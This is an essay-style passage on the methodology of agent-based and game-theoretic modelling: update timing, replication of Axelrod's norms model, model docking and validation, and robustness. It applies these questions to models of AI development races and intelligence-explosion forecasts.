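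The scores along a straight border between cooperators and defectors show why timing can matter so much. When *b* = 1.9, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9, and one on the border, with three defecting neighbours, scores 6. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 × 1.9 = 5.7.

- If all squares update together, every border defector sees a cooperator with 6 and switches. The cooperators gain a whole row.
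- If one border defector switches alone, the defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours each and score 7.6. The best-scoring cooperators near them have only 7. These two defectors therefore stay as they are, and the newcomer, who scores 4, switches back at its next turn.

Defectors can still advance under either rule, because a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 9.5, more than any cooperator can score. Updating agents one at a time removes one of the ways cooperators can advance without removing any of the defectors' ways. A full run also has many borders that aren't straight, so this calculation can't replace the simulation.

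Nowak and colleagues replied that their conclusion did not depend on simultaneous updating. They acknowledged that their earlier work had used regular grids, discrete time, and a rule that the highest scorer always won. The essential results held when they placed the players at random in two or three dimensions, or made winning partly a matter of chance. They said the results also held in continuous time, contrary to Huberman and Glance.

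The effect of update timing depends on *b*. In the example above, the lone newcomer switches back only if 4*b* exceeds 7, so *b* must be greater than 1.75. At *b* = 1.6, its defecting neighbours score 6.4 and copy a cooperator that scores 7, so cooperators can advance one at a time. Huberman and Glance could therefore be right that a particular striking result came from synchronous updating, even though Nowak and colleagues may also be right that neighbourhoods can sustain cooperation without it.

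Later work showed that timing can also have the opposite effect. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each prefers that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. *Cooperation in structured populations*, a page on the interactive simulation website EvoLudo, describes a version in which each player cooperates with some probability. Placing the players on a grid promotes cooperation only if they update at different times, and reduces it if they update together. The page notes that this contradicts the established view that random elements such as staggered updating should help defectors.

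The right kind of timing depends on the population being modeled. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* explains that simultaneous updating represents populations with separate generations, and staggered updating represents those with overlapping ones. A biologist who studies an insect that lives for one season has reason to choose simultaneous updating. Someone who simulates companies would have to find out when the companies revise their policies. In Han and colleagues' race model, one developer copies at a time, so Huberman and Glance's criticism does not apply to it directly. But the dispute shows that a technique's record of use can hide a problem, since simultaneous updating was standard and its users had little reason to suspect it until somebody tried a different timing.

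### The toolkit of the race models

Han and colleagues' model combines three techniques from evolutionary game theory: the logistic copying rule, the assumption that new strategies appear rarely, and a large, well-mixed population. Each has been useful elsewhere, but some suit AI companies better than others.

Physicists use the logistic curve to describe how particles fill energy levels, and economists use it to describe how people choose between products. In biology, copying represents reproduction, since animals that do better leave more offspring. The wider theory has some experimental support there. In 1987, Manfred Milinski put sticklebacks near a predator, each with a mirror that made it seem to have a companion. The fish went closer to the predator when the companion appeared to keep up than when it appeared to fall back, as expected if they cooperated conditionally. This supports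 the idea of a conditional strategy, but the experiment did not test the copying rule, which describes how strategies spread.

For the two-strategy race, the exact shape of the logistic curve needs little support because the tipping point doesn't depend on it. With 100 developers, the population switched from mostly unsafe to mostly safe at a risk of 0.664. The switch would happen at the same risk under any other rule in which a larger difference in earnings makes copying the better earner more likely, and copying the worse earner always remains possible. At that risk, the safe strategy's lead with *k* safe developers is the exact opposite of its lead with 100 − *k*, because the lead changes by the same amount with each additional safe developer. The chances of gaining and losing a safe developer therefore cancel out in pairs under any such rule.

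This result still assumes that developers copy each other at all. A laboratory may well adopt a rival's training method after seeing it succeed, but that is weak evidence that it would adopt the rival's approach to safety testing, which it can't easily observe.

The assumption that new strategies are rare also makes sense in biology, where errors in copying any particular gene are rare. But when Arne Traulsen and colleagues (2010) had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, the participants changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. AI companies might also change strategy this way after a change of leadership or an accident. If such changes are equally common in both directions, they don't move the tipping point of the two-strategy race, but they make the switch more gradual by pulling the share of safe developers towards one half. The effect could be larger with three strategies,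 because Han and colleagues' shortcut never has safe, unsafe and conditional developers present together, and how well a conditional developer does depends on which developers it meets.

The well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to interact with and copy everyone else, is the hardest of the three to defend. It describes bacteria in a shaken flask reasonably well, but *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*, a chapter of an open textbook on these models, calls it an "unrealistic assumption" for populations in general. Frontier AI development also involves a handful of companies rather than a hundred, and the number of developers changes the result. The table below applies the takeover formula to smaller populations, with the payoffs of the nine-round race and β = 0.1. Developers still race in pairs and copy at random.

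| Developers in the population | Risk at which safety becomes more common | Share of time safe at a risk of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.664 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.701 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.749 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.826 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.956 | 4% |

At a risk of 0.7, five developers are careless most of the time, but a regulator who used the standard population of 100 with the same rules would conclude that developers become careful by themselves. The results differ because no developer races against itself. In a population of one safe and one unsafe developer, each races only the other and the loser copies the winner, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever it beats safe behaviour, even if both developers would earn more by being safe. In a population of 100, a safe developer also earns from races against many other safe ones, which makes others more likely to copy it.

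Real laboratories probably don't copy at random either. Suppose that one of five developers is always unsafe and never copies anyone, perhaps because its founder thinks the danger is exaggerated. If the risk is 0.9 and the other four are safe, the four earn 45.6 on average and the unsafe one earns 12.2. The four have little reason to imitate it, so this mixture can last a long time. But Han and colleagues' shortcut assigns all the time to states in which every developer behaves the same way, so it would leave out this mixture even though the industry might spend most of its time there.

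## Replication, documentation and criticism among modellers

Synchronous updating went largely unquestioned until Huberman and Glance, who had not built the original model, reran it with the timing changed. A modeller can test every line of a program and still miss a problem like this, because people rarely check choices they don't know they have made. If a model's written description leaves ten yes-or-no details open, 1,024 different programs fit it, and the original modeller has probably run only one. A second modeller who works from the description alone will fill in some of those details differently, and if the results change, both learn that at least one of them matters.

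David, Fachada and Rosa (2017), in *Verifying and Validating Simulations*, hold that nobody should call a program verified with reasonable confidence until someone has replicated it or matched it against another model. They cite Bruce Edmonds and David Hales, who wrote two independent versions of a published model of cooperation. A subtle difference in one component changed the conclusion.

### A norm that held for a hundred generations

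The most instructive replication concerns a model that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1986. Axelrod wanted to know how a social norm can survive when punishing offenders also hurts the punisher. In each round, each of his 20 agents gets one chance to defect. For each chance, the model randomly draws *S*, the probability that any given other agent will see the defection. A defector gains 3 points, and everyone else loses 1. A witness may punish the defector, in which case the witness loses 2 points and the defector loses 9.

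An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness, each of which can be 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. An agent defects when its boldness exceeds *S*, and it punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After four rounds, agents who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional mutations introduce new strategies.

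Axelrod concluded that the norm against defection collapses in this game, because agents who leave the punishing to others do better. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see a defection and do not punish it. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm held every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

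Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rewrote both versions and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed Axelrod's first conclusion but not his second. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as he had reported, but it usually collapsed in the long run. Initial conditions did not affect the long-run outcome, because mutation can move the population from any state to any other.

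The reason for the collapse is easiest to see in a population where everyone always punishes. An agent with boldness *b* defects with probability *b*, and a given neighbour both faces a defection and sees it with probability *b*²/2. The bold agent therefore gains 3*b* and loses 19 × 9 × *b*²/2, while each of the others loses *b* from the defection and *b*² from the cost of punishing. Its lead over them is

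4*b* − 84.5*b*²,

which is largest at *b* = 4/169, or about 0.02. The program allows no value between 0 and 1/7, and at 1/7 the lead is −1.15 per round, so selection pushes boldness to zero. Now nobody defects, so nobody has to punish, and vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score. It drifts up and down by chance. If it drifts low enough before a bold mutant turns up, the mutant goes unpunished and its offspring take over.

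This also explains Galan and Izquierdo's odd finding that the norm held in almost all runs when they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10. With the higher reward, an agent with boldness 1/7 trails by only 0.15, so slightly bold agents linger, defections keep happening, and agents who fail to punish get caught.

Other changes made the norm collapse sooner. Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm's costs and penalties by ten, which they considered more realistic, since people may complain to a latecomer but rarely to colleagues who let the lateness pass. In the original model, an agent could gain at most 3 in a round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for not punishing. They also tried three other rules for spreading successful strategies. Under one, which repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score, the long-run probability of collapse was close to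 one.

Galan and Izquierdo say they are not criticising Axelrod, who had far less computing power than they did. But his conclusion was about metanorms, and his runs supported it only for one program over a short period. Galan and Izquierdo argue that generations in such a model don't correspond to any fixed length of time, so nobody can say whether generation 100 is next year or next century. This is their answer to the objection that only the short run matters, because a society changes its rules long before a million generations have passed. The race models have the same difficulty. Han and colleagues also report long-run frequencies, and an AI race might end well before its developers have copied one another often enough to reach them.

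### Replicating the replication

Five years later, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) rebuilt the model again in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*. Only 128 of their 1,000 long runs, about 13%, ended in collapse, compared with the nearly 70% they reported for Galan and Izquierdo's version.

They traced the difference to what happens when all the agents tie. If nobody defects, everyone scores zero, so the average and standard deviation are both zero. Under a literal reading of Axelrod's rule, every agent is then one standard deviation above average and leaves two offspring. Galan and Izquierdo followed this reading, then deleted 20 of the 40 offspring at random. The random deletion changes how vengeful the population is even though no agent has done better than another. If half the agents are vengeful, their number typically changes by one or two per generation. Mahmoud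 and colleagues thought this defeated the purpose of the rule and gave each tied agent one offspring, which removes the need for random deletion.

Galan and Izquierdo describe their choice in a footnote and warn that a different one could alter the long-run results significantly. Someone who read only the abstract would not know about this warning, and neither would someone who cited the paper for the claim that metanorms fail.

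The effect of mutation is just as unstable. Galan and Izquierdo had found that a lower mutation rate makes the norm collapse sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues confirmed this at first, when the norm collapsed in about 80% of runs at a rate of 0.005, but at 0.0001 it survived in every run. They used only ten runs for most rates, so exactly how the frequency of collapse varies with the mutation rate is uncertain.

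Work by three teams over 24 years has shown that Axelrod's model doesn't establish whether metanorms sustain cooperation in the long run, because the answer depends on details that his theory doesn't specify. Neither replication alone would have shown this.

### Making two models agree

Researchers replicate a model by rebuilding it. They can also align, or "dock", two models that different people built for different purposes, by trying to make them produce the same results. In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues docked Sugarscape with Axelrod's model of how culture spreads between neighbouring villages. Sugarscape is a much larger artificial world in which agents also move, eat, trade and fight. The team switched off most of its features and gave it Axelrod's rule for cultural change, under which neighbours who are already similar influence each other more.

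They distinguished three grades of equivalence:

- Numerical identity means that the two models give exactly the same numbers, which nobody should expect of models that use chance.
- Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests can't tell the two sets of results apart.
- Relational equivalence means that the results show the same pattern, for example that diversity first rises and then falls as the territory grows.

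The team aimed for the second grade and reached it in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the largest grid, where Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 distinct cultural regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. The likely cause was a discrepancy that the team had noticed but dismissed as small. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn before any agent had a second, while Axelrod's model drew an agent at random each time, so some acted twice before others had acted at all. When the team switched Sugarscape to Axelrod's method, the difference in results was no longer statistically significant.

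Axtell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their test. It counts a failure to find a difference between the models as a success, and differences are harder to detect in small samples, so using a smaller sample makes success more likely. They would prefer to assume that the models differ by more than a stated amount and try to reject that assumption.

We can dock the two race models, which put the switch to safety at risks of about 0.78 and 0.66, with a few lines of algebra. If we average the 2020 model's earnings over whole races instead of over rounds, and again ignore the small round payoffs, safety spreads when

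*B*/2 > (1 − *p*) × (*B* + *B*/2),

or *p* > 2/3. The switch in the 2026 game approaches the same 2/3 as its prize grows. Almost the whole disagreement therefore comes from one accounting choice. The agreement at 2/3 is no evidence about AI companies, since we produced it by making the models nearly identical. But the exercise does tell an empirical researcher what to look into, namely whether a company that finishes early can put the time it saved to profitable use.

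### Descriptions and code

Axelrod's model was very simple, but Axtell and colleagues still needed a meeting to clear up ambiguities in his text. Modellers have since tried to write descriptions that can be understood without one. Their most widely used standard is the ODD protocol, a template for describing a model under the headings Overview, Design concepts and Details. It works as a checklist, so an author who forgets to state the order in which agents act will notice the omission. An extended version, ODD + D, covers human decision-making.

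Providing a template doesn't ensure that modellers fill it in properly. *VISA* (2026), which proposes machine-readable model descriptions, cites a survey of the field's main journal that found many articles lacked the information needed to rebuild their models independently, even where guidelines existed. Radax and Rengs (2009) faced this problem when they replicated Joshua Epstein's demographic version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They matched the pattern of his results but only some of the numbers, and suspected unstated assumptions. So they generated many versions of the model, one for each way of reading the ambiguous passages, and checked which came closest to the original.

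Publishing the program would seem to settle whether a model matches its specification. *The code is the model* argues for treating the source code as the real specification and the prose as mere documentation. On this view, discrepancies between the specification and what the model does disappear "by definition".

Mismatches between an article's prose and its program matter because policy makers read the prose. If an article says that developers copy the most successful rival, but the program makes them copy the most recent one, the article's conclusion lacks support however we define "the model". Shared code is valuable because it lets outsiders find such mismatches. But rerunning a program reproduces its mistakes along with its results, which is a good reason to try rebuilding it before opening the original code, as Axtell and colleagues deliberately did.

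For a long time outsiders seldom had access to a model's code. Marco Janssen (2017), in *The Practice of Archiving Model Code of Agent-Based Models*, checked 2,367 articles published between 1990 and 2014 and found that about 10% made their code available, and that publicly funded work was no more likely to do so. A later survey of 7,500 publications, *On code sharing and model documentation of published individual and agent-based models* (Janssen, Pritchard and Lee, 2020), found that the share had risen over time. Modellers can now deposit their code in the CoMSES library, which also checks on request that it runs and is adequately documented.

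Shared code also lets people test whether an old result holds under new conditions. In Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s, programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and the winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Volunteers have since collected more than 250 strategies in an open library. *A new preprint* (2025) describes a tournament among all of them. Tit for Tat did not win, and the best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Nearly all of the top 15 were strategies that researchers had trained by machine learning. Tit for Tat's original win was valid, but it depended a good deal on which strategies it played against. The conditional strategies in the race models closely resemble Tit for Tat and have been tested against very few others.

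### Who decides that a model is good?

These practices test whether a program does what its description says and whether its results hold up under small changes, but not whether the model accurately describes anything real. The field has never settled on a standard for judging that.

Part of the explanation is historical. A social simulation community began to form in the early 1990s, when people from computer science, engineering, cognitive science and several social sciences took up the method. They argued mainly that it let them represent the actors themselves, whereas traditional social research studies relations between variables. Newcomers learned these arguments from a few founding texts. Philosophers were meanwhile debating simulation with examples from physics and climate science, and the two groups had little contact. Modellers came to agree much more on why artificial societies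 are worth building than on how to tell whether one is right. In 2021, Istrate's *Models we Can Trust* still reported no consensus on what verification and validation mean.

Petra Ahrweiler and Nigel Gilbert have offered a standard of their own since 2005. Roughly, their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody observes a social process except through some theory or interest.
2. We can therefore compare a simulation only with somebody's observations of the process, never with the process itself.
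3. The people who will use the simulation have authority over which observations count.
4. So a simulation is good if it gives its users what they wanted to get from the real thing.

The first two steps are plausible, and they apply to physics too. The first problem is with (3), because users can disagree. Suppose a ministry and an industry association both want a model of a short AI race in which the risk of a setback is 0.25. At that risk, the 2020 model supports leaving the developers alone and the 2026 game supports stepping in. Each party could adopt the model that suits it and be fully satisfied, but they can't both be right about the same race.

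Arnold (2019), in *Validation of Computer Simulations from a Kuhnian Perspective*, raises a related worry about bias. An administration that commissions a study of its own procedures may be more interested in having them vindicated than examined.

Users can still supply evidence when they know things that the modellers don't. *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Moss, 2008) defends companion modelling, in which the people concerned help to design the model and explain why they and others behave as they do. The aim is often to help them negotiate, for instance over a shared resource, and their acceptance of the model then matters a great deal. Their acceptance is much weaker support for a claim about the effects of a new law, which none of them has experienced.

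Modellers' own opinion that their models are useful is weak evidence for the models' conclusions. *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?* (2025) reviewed agent-based models of COVID-19 and found that about two-thirds of the studies described their models or outputs as useful for policy makers or other researchers, and that only 36% explicitly built on an existing model.

Arnold argues that large parts of social simulation are still "prescientific", meaning that they have not yet produced results that anyone can confirm by some reasonable procedure. He cites a survey in which 65% of articles on agent-based models had not properly validated them. He explains this by drawing on Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists learn their trade more from admired examples than from rules. Axelrod's work on cooperation is one of the most admired examples in social simulation, but in Arnold's view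 it had failed empirically by the mid-1990s. People who imitate it learn that a model can become famous without being tested.

Arnold allows that an untested model can be a good thought experiment, but doubts that dozens of variations on it can all be good ones. He also makes exceptions. The "garbage can" model of decision-making in organisations is just as stylised as Axelrod's, yet researchers use it to describe real cases, perhaps because its subject is narrower. Modellers who advise governments often check their work thoroughly. The builders of an Australian population model fitted it to survey data, compared its projections with those of other models, tested each module separately and checked whether the simulated life histories made sense.

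By this standard, the first race models are respectable thought experiments, but the criticism applies to the policy advice that came with them. Arnold adds that a young field deserves some patience, as long as it learns from its failures.

### Criticism of AI models

The most thorough public review of an AI forecast so far was published outside academic journals. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, along with a model of when AI would match the best human programmers. That June a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model after reading both its code and the write-up.

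One part of the model extrapolated AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5, the third 4.05, and the infinite series adds up to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. As titotal objected, this makes the forecast very insensitive to what AI can do today. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach 160 hours, about a working month, from three starting points.

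| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 76 months | 40 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 126 months | 46 months |

When doubling times shrink, overstating today's horizon by a factor of 60,000 shifts the forecast date by only about 15 months. titotal also reported that the program did not use a curve that the write-up presented as part of the forecast.

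Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He still thought shrinking doubling times were plausible, because an AI that can handle a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year one. That argument is reasonable, but it is a claim about AI, not a result of the model, and the table shows how much of the forecast depends on it. In December 2025 the team replaced the model with one that gave the later date for full coding automation already mentioned.

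In early 2026 the team also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, and judged that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, a milestone two years away in the scenario would take about three years. The forecasters graded their own work, and one year is a short test, but their published predictions were specific enough for others to grade too.

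The race models have had less scrutiny of this kind. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts wrote the 2020 model. In various combinations with colleagues, they also wrote most of its early extensions, which add sanctions, voluntary commitments and networks of developers. The two 2026 studies kept the 2020 model's values for benefit, cost and speed. No outside group appears to have published a replication.

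A replication would take little work, since the payoffs and the copying rule fit on a page. If one person rebuilt the long race from the verbal description of setbacks and another from the published table of average payoffs, they would soon find the conflict between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25 worked out earlier.

### Which checks can find which errors

Community checks find errors when the checker is free to reach a different result and has some reason to look for one. Istrate proposes a systematic version, in which researchers start from a model's conclusion and search for an order of events, a network or a starting point under which it fails. In the copying race, the careless developer who never copies anyone is one such counterexample, because it contradicts the claim that the whole industry ends up careful at high risk.

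The checks differ in what they can reach, as four of the problems above and in the earlier race calculations show.

| Problem | Rerun the authors' program | Rebuild from the description | Ask people in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's runs were too short | Yes, if run for longer | Yes, if run for longer | No |
| The rule for ties drives the collapse | Only if someone suspects it | Likely, if two teams read it differently | No |
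| Words and payoff table disagree about setbacks | No | Yes | No |
| AI companies may not copy successful rivals | No | No | Perhaps |

Of these checks, only asking people in the industry can address the last problem. It is also the check most likely to produce agreement without evidence, since a company's staff may approve of a model that portrays them favorably. Their approval would be more informative if, before learning what the model implied, they wrote down how their company had responded to a rival's last few releases.

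## When agreement between different models counts as evidence

By rebuilding a model from its description, modellers find out whether its result survives a second programmer. They can also change the model on purpose and see whether the result survives that. If it does, they call the result robust. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman distinguished three kinds of robustness in 2008:

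- Parameter robustness means that the result persists when the numbers change. In the nine-round race, the switch to safety stays close to a risk of 0.66 while the prize grows a hundredfold.
- Structural robustness means that the result persists when an assumption about how the system works changes. The position of that switch lacks it, because it moves to about 0.78 if carelessness also brings the prize sooner, as in the 2020 race model.
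- Representational robustness means that the result persists when we express the same assumptions in a different mathematical form. The growing energy of the simulated spring lacked it, because it came from the time steps and not from the law.

Robustness tells us something about models. Whether it also makes a claim about the world more believable is a matter of dispute.

### Independent lies and shared ones

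In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for counting agreement between models as evidence. He held that no model of a population can be general, realistic and precise at once, so every model biologists use contains falsehoods. He suggested treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

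Models of predators and prey are a standard example. Vito Volterra's equations from the 1920s imply that anything that kills both, such as fishing or a broad pesticide, raises the ratio of prey to predators. The result also holds when modellers limit the prey's food supply, or simulate individual animals instead of solving equations.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement guarantees truth only if we know that one of the models is true. If all of them are false, or we can't tell, they may agree because they share a false assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that we give a claim a 50% chance of being true. A model is certain to yield the claim if the claim is true, and has a 30% chance of yielding it if the claim is false. One model that yields the claim raises our confidence to 77%, and three models with independent errors raise it to 97%. But if all three share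 a false assumption that makes them err together, our confidence stays at 77%.

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended robustness analysis in economics in 2010. They separated assumptions about the mechanism being studied from assumptions added only to make the mathematics manageable. Nobody believes the second kind, but modellers often can't derive anything without them. By swapping one such assumption for another, modellers learn whether a conclusion depends on it or on the mechanism. Researchers then know what to look for in the world, though they haven't shown that the mechanism operates there. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied a year later that economists seldom replace all their convenient assumptions, so some remain in every version.

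The defence and the objections are compatible if we state robust results conditionally. Volterra's result, for example, is that if predators and prey affect each other in a certain way then, other things being equal, killing both favours the prey. To state a comparable result about AI races, we need to know which assumptions the race models share.

### A family of race models

In the 2020 race model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) kept that model's payoffs but placed the developers on networks, where they interact only with their neighbours. On a square grid, where each developer has four or eight neighbours, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a few have very many, unsafe development became much rarer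 at almost every level of risk, in both short and long races.

The payoffs may explain this. In a short race with a risk of 0.6, a careless developer expects 60.5 per round against a careful rival, but only 30.6 if its neighbours then copy it. A careful developer expects 1.8 against a careless rival, but 51 once that rival has copied it. A developer with many links has many imitators, whose copying lowers its payoff if it is careless and raises it if it is careful.

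Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that inequality among firms reduces the need for regulation, and that regulators could influence a whole population through a few well-connected members. If they had tried only grids, they would have reported that the network hardly matters. But their finding probably doesn't apply to frontier AI. They simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers with four links each on average, whereas in an industry of five companies, four links each would connect every company to all the others.

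Earlier work let developers punish any unsafe rival by slowing it down. At low risk, this suppressed fast development that would have left everyone better off. A regulator who wanted to punish only in the dilemma zone would have to know the risk and speed of each race in advance. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree beforehand to be safe, and only those who break such an agreement face punishment. Developers can also sign and then cheat, or refuse to sign and work unsafely in the open.

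Han and colleagues report that commitments backed by punishment lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every kind of short race they consider. In the dilemma zone, more developers are safe than under punishment alone, and when risk is low, developers remain free to work fast. They also tested their assumption that willing signers work unsafely when their rival refuses to sign. Levels of safety were similar when these developers stayed safe instead. But "socially beneficial" again covers only the developers' payoffs, not any harm to outsiders.

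Both papers place the dilemma zone of a short race exactly where the 2020 model did, but they reused its calculation, so their agreement doesn't make the result more credible. The three models also share the copying rule and the assumption that only careless developers lose their earnings in a setback. If AI companies don't copy the safety practices of successful rivals, all three models are wrong in the same way, as Orzack and Sober feared.

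### Racing and pacing

A model from outside this family provides a better test. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether profit-seeking firms could slow frontier AI without government intervention, a question leading AI executives had raised that September. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms calculate instead of copying, and the race has no finish line. A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *A*′, earns profit at the rate e^(*uA* − *vA*′), so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it.

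Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for firms to race at full speed. When the danger is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which firms wait for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria.

The simplest case has a constant danger *h* per year whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose that a year of full-speed work adds one unit of capability, that *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1, and that safety research moves at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5). If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of *u* − *v* = 0.2 a year. If both keep level with safety research, their profits grow at 0.1 a year with no danger. So both are better off pacing when *h* is above

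(1 − *g*)(*u* − *v*) = 0.10.

A firm that broke away would gain nothing, because its rival would see the move and race after it at once. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium above 0.10. Racing remains one until *h* reaches

(1 − *g*)*u* = 0.15,

where a firm that already had a lead would prefer to wait for safety research.

At *h* = 0.12, the firms could either pace or race. Pacing avoids disaster altogether, while racing carries a 45% chance of a disaster within five years. If government funding raised the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.55 of full speed, the two limits would fall to 0.09 and 0.135, and 0.12 would still lie between them. The model doesn't determine whether firms that were racing would keep racing or take the policy as a signal to slow down together, which would remove the 45% risk. If the funding raised the speed to 0.7 instead, the limits would fall to 0.06 and 0.09,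 and racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety research makes pacing an equilibrium in more cases and racing in fewer. A government can learn from this which outcomes are possible, but not which one it will get. In the nine-round race, the copying rule determined which of two stable conventions emerged. Without such a rule, we would need evidence about what each firm expects the other to do.

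The same example casts doubt on the claim that competition makes developers careless. A lone firm with this profit formula would also race until *h* reached 0.15. At 0.12 it would race for certain, whereas two firms might pace. In this simple case, adding a rival can make a firm more careful and doesn't make it less careful at any level of danger.

The 2020 model and the one by Armstrong and colleagues give the opposite answer. The table shows where the models differ.

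| Model | How developers choose | Who loses from a disaster | Is there a prize for coming first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 race model | They copy higher earners | Careless developers | Yes |
| Cimpeanu and colleagues | They copy higher earners | Careless developers | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | They copy higher earners | Careless developers | Yes |
| Armstrong and colleagues | They calculate once | Everyone | Yes |
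| Fudenberg and Koh | They calculate continuously | Both firms | No |

The prize seems to explain the difference. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams don't copy each other and a disaster hurts all of them, but a rival still makes them less careful because winning is worth something. In Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit by the same percentage however fast the firm works, so it gives the firm no extra reason to hurry. They chose this formula to simplify the analysis, and one that rewarded the leader more steeply might well restore the usual result.

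The comparison therefore supports the claim that if coming first brings a large reward and care slows development, having a rival tends to make developers less careful over some range of risks. This holds whether developers copy each other or calculate their best choice, and no matter who suffers the disaster. None of the models can establish whether coming first in AI does bring such a reward.

### What rivals know about each other

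On whether laboratories should share information about their capabilities, the models disagree, and it is possible to see why.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases the danger. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1, and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, as calculated earlier. If both capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because if it were any more careful, the other team could win by neglecting safety. The average lead between two random capabilities is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

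The effect varies widely around that average, depending on the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.9, publishing the capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, while with a lead of 0.1 it raises the chance from 50% to 90%. Information makes a quarter of these races safer and three quarters more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who also modelled how victory depends on the size of a lead, stress these two opposing effects. States may discover that they are far enough apart to compete safely, or that they are close and need to hurry, so on this account the overall effect of sharing information depends on the situation.

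Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency. When a firm can hide its newest systems for a fixed time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This makes breaking away more tempting and pacing harder to sustain.

These results don't contradict one another, because "information" means something different in each model. In the 2013 model, teams learn where they stand before making a single choice. In the 2026 model, firms see each other's moves in time to respond. A law requiring laboratories to report on their unreleased systems would provide both kinds of information. It might encourage two close rivals to hurry, but it might also reassure each that the other hadn't pulled ahead. A government considering such a law could ask whether the laboratories are able to respond to what they learn, since counting how many models favour disclosure wouldn't settle the matter.

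### Infinite growth and the length of a loop

In takeoff models, the most dramatic result is infinite growth in a finite time. Most recent models start from a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced for technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find (it has nothing to do with copying). Once AI does all the research, better software means more research effort, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. If *c* absorbs the constant of proportionality, the law becomes

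d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β).

The growth rate, d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*, is then *cA*^(λ−β). If λ is smaller than β, each improvement slows growth down. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, each improvement speeds growth up, and starting from a growth rate *g*₀, *A* becomes infinite at time

1 / ((λ − β)*g*₀).

Researchers call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research effort, so the condition for infinite growth is *r* > 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this condition with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, *A* becomes infinite after 16.65 months.

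In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research as evidence that *r* exceeds 1. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the assumptions stylised. Agreement between the subfields makes it less likely that one odd dataset produced the result, but it doesn't test the growth law, because researchers used a law of this kind to interpret the data.

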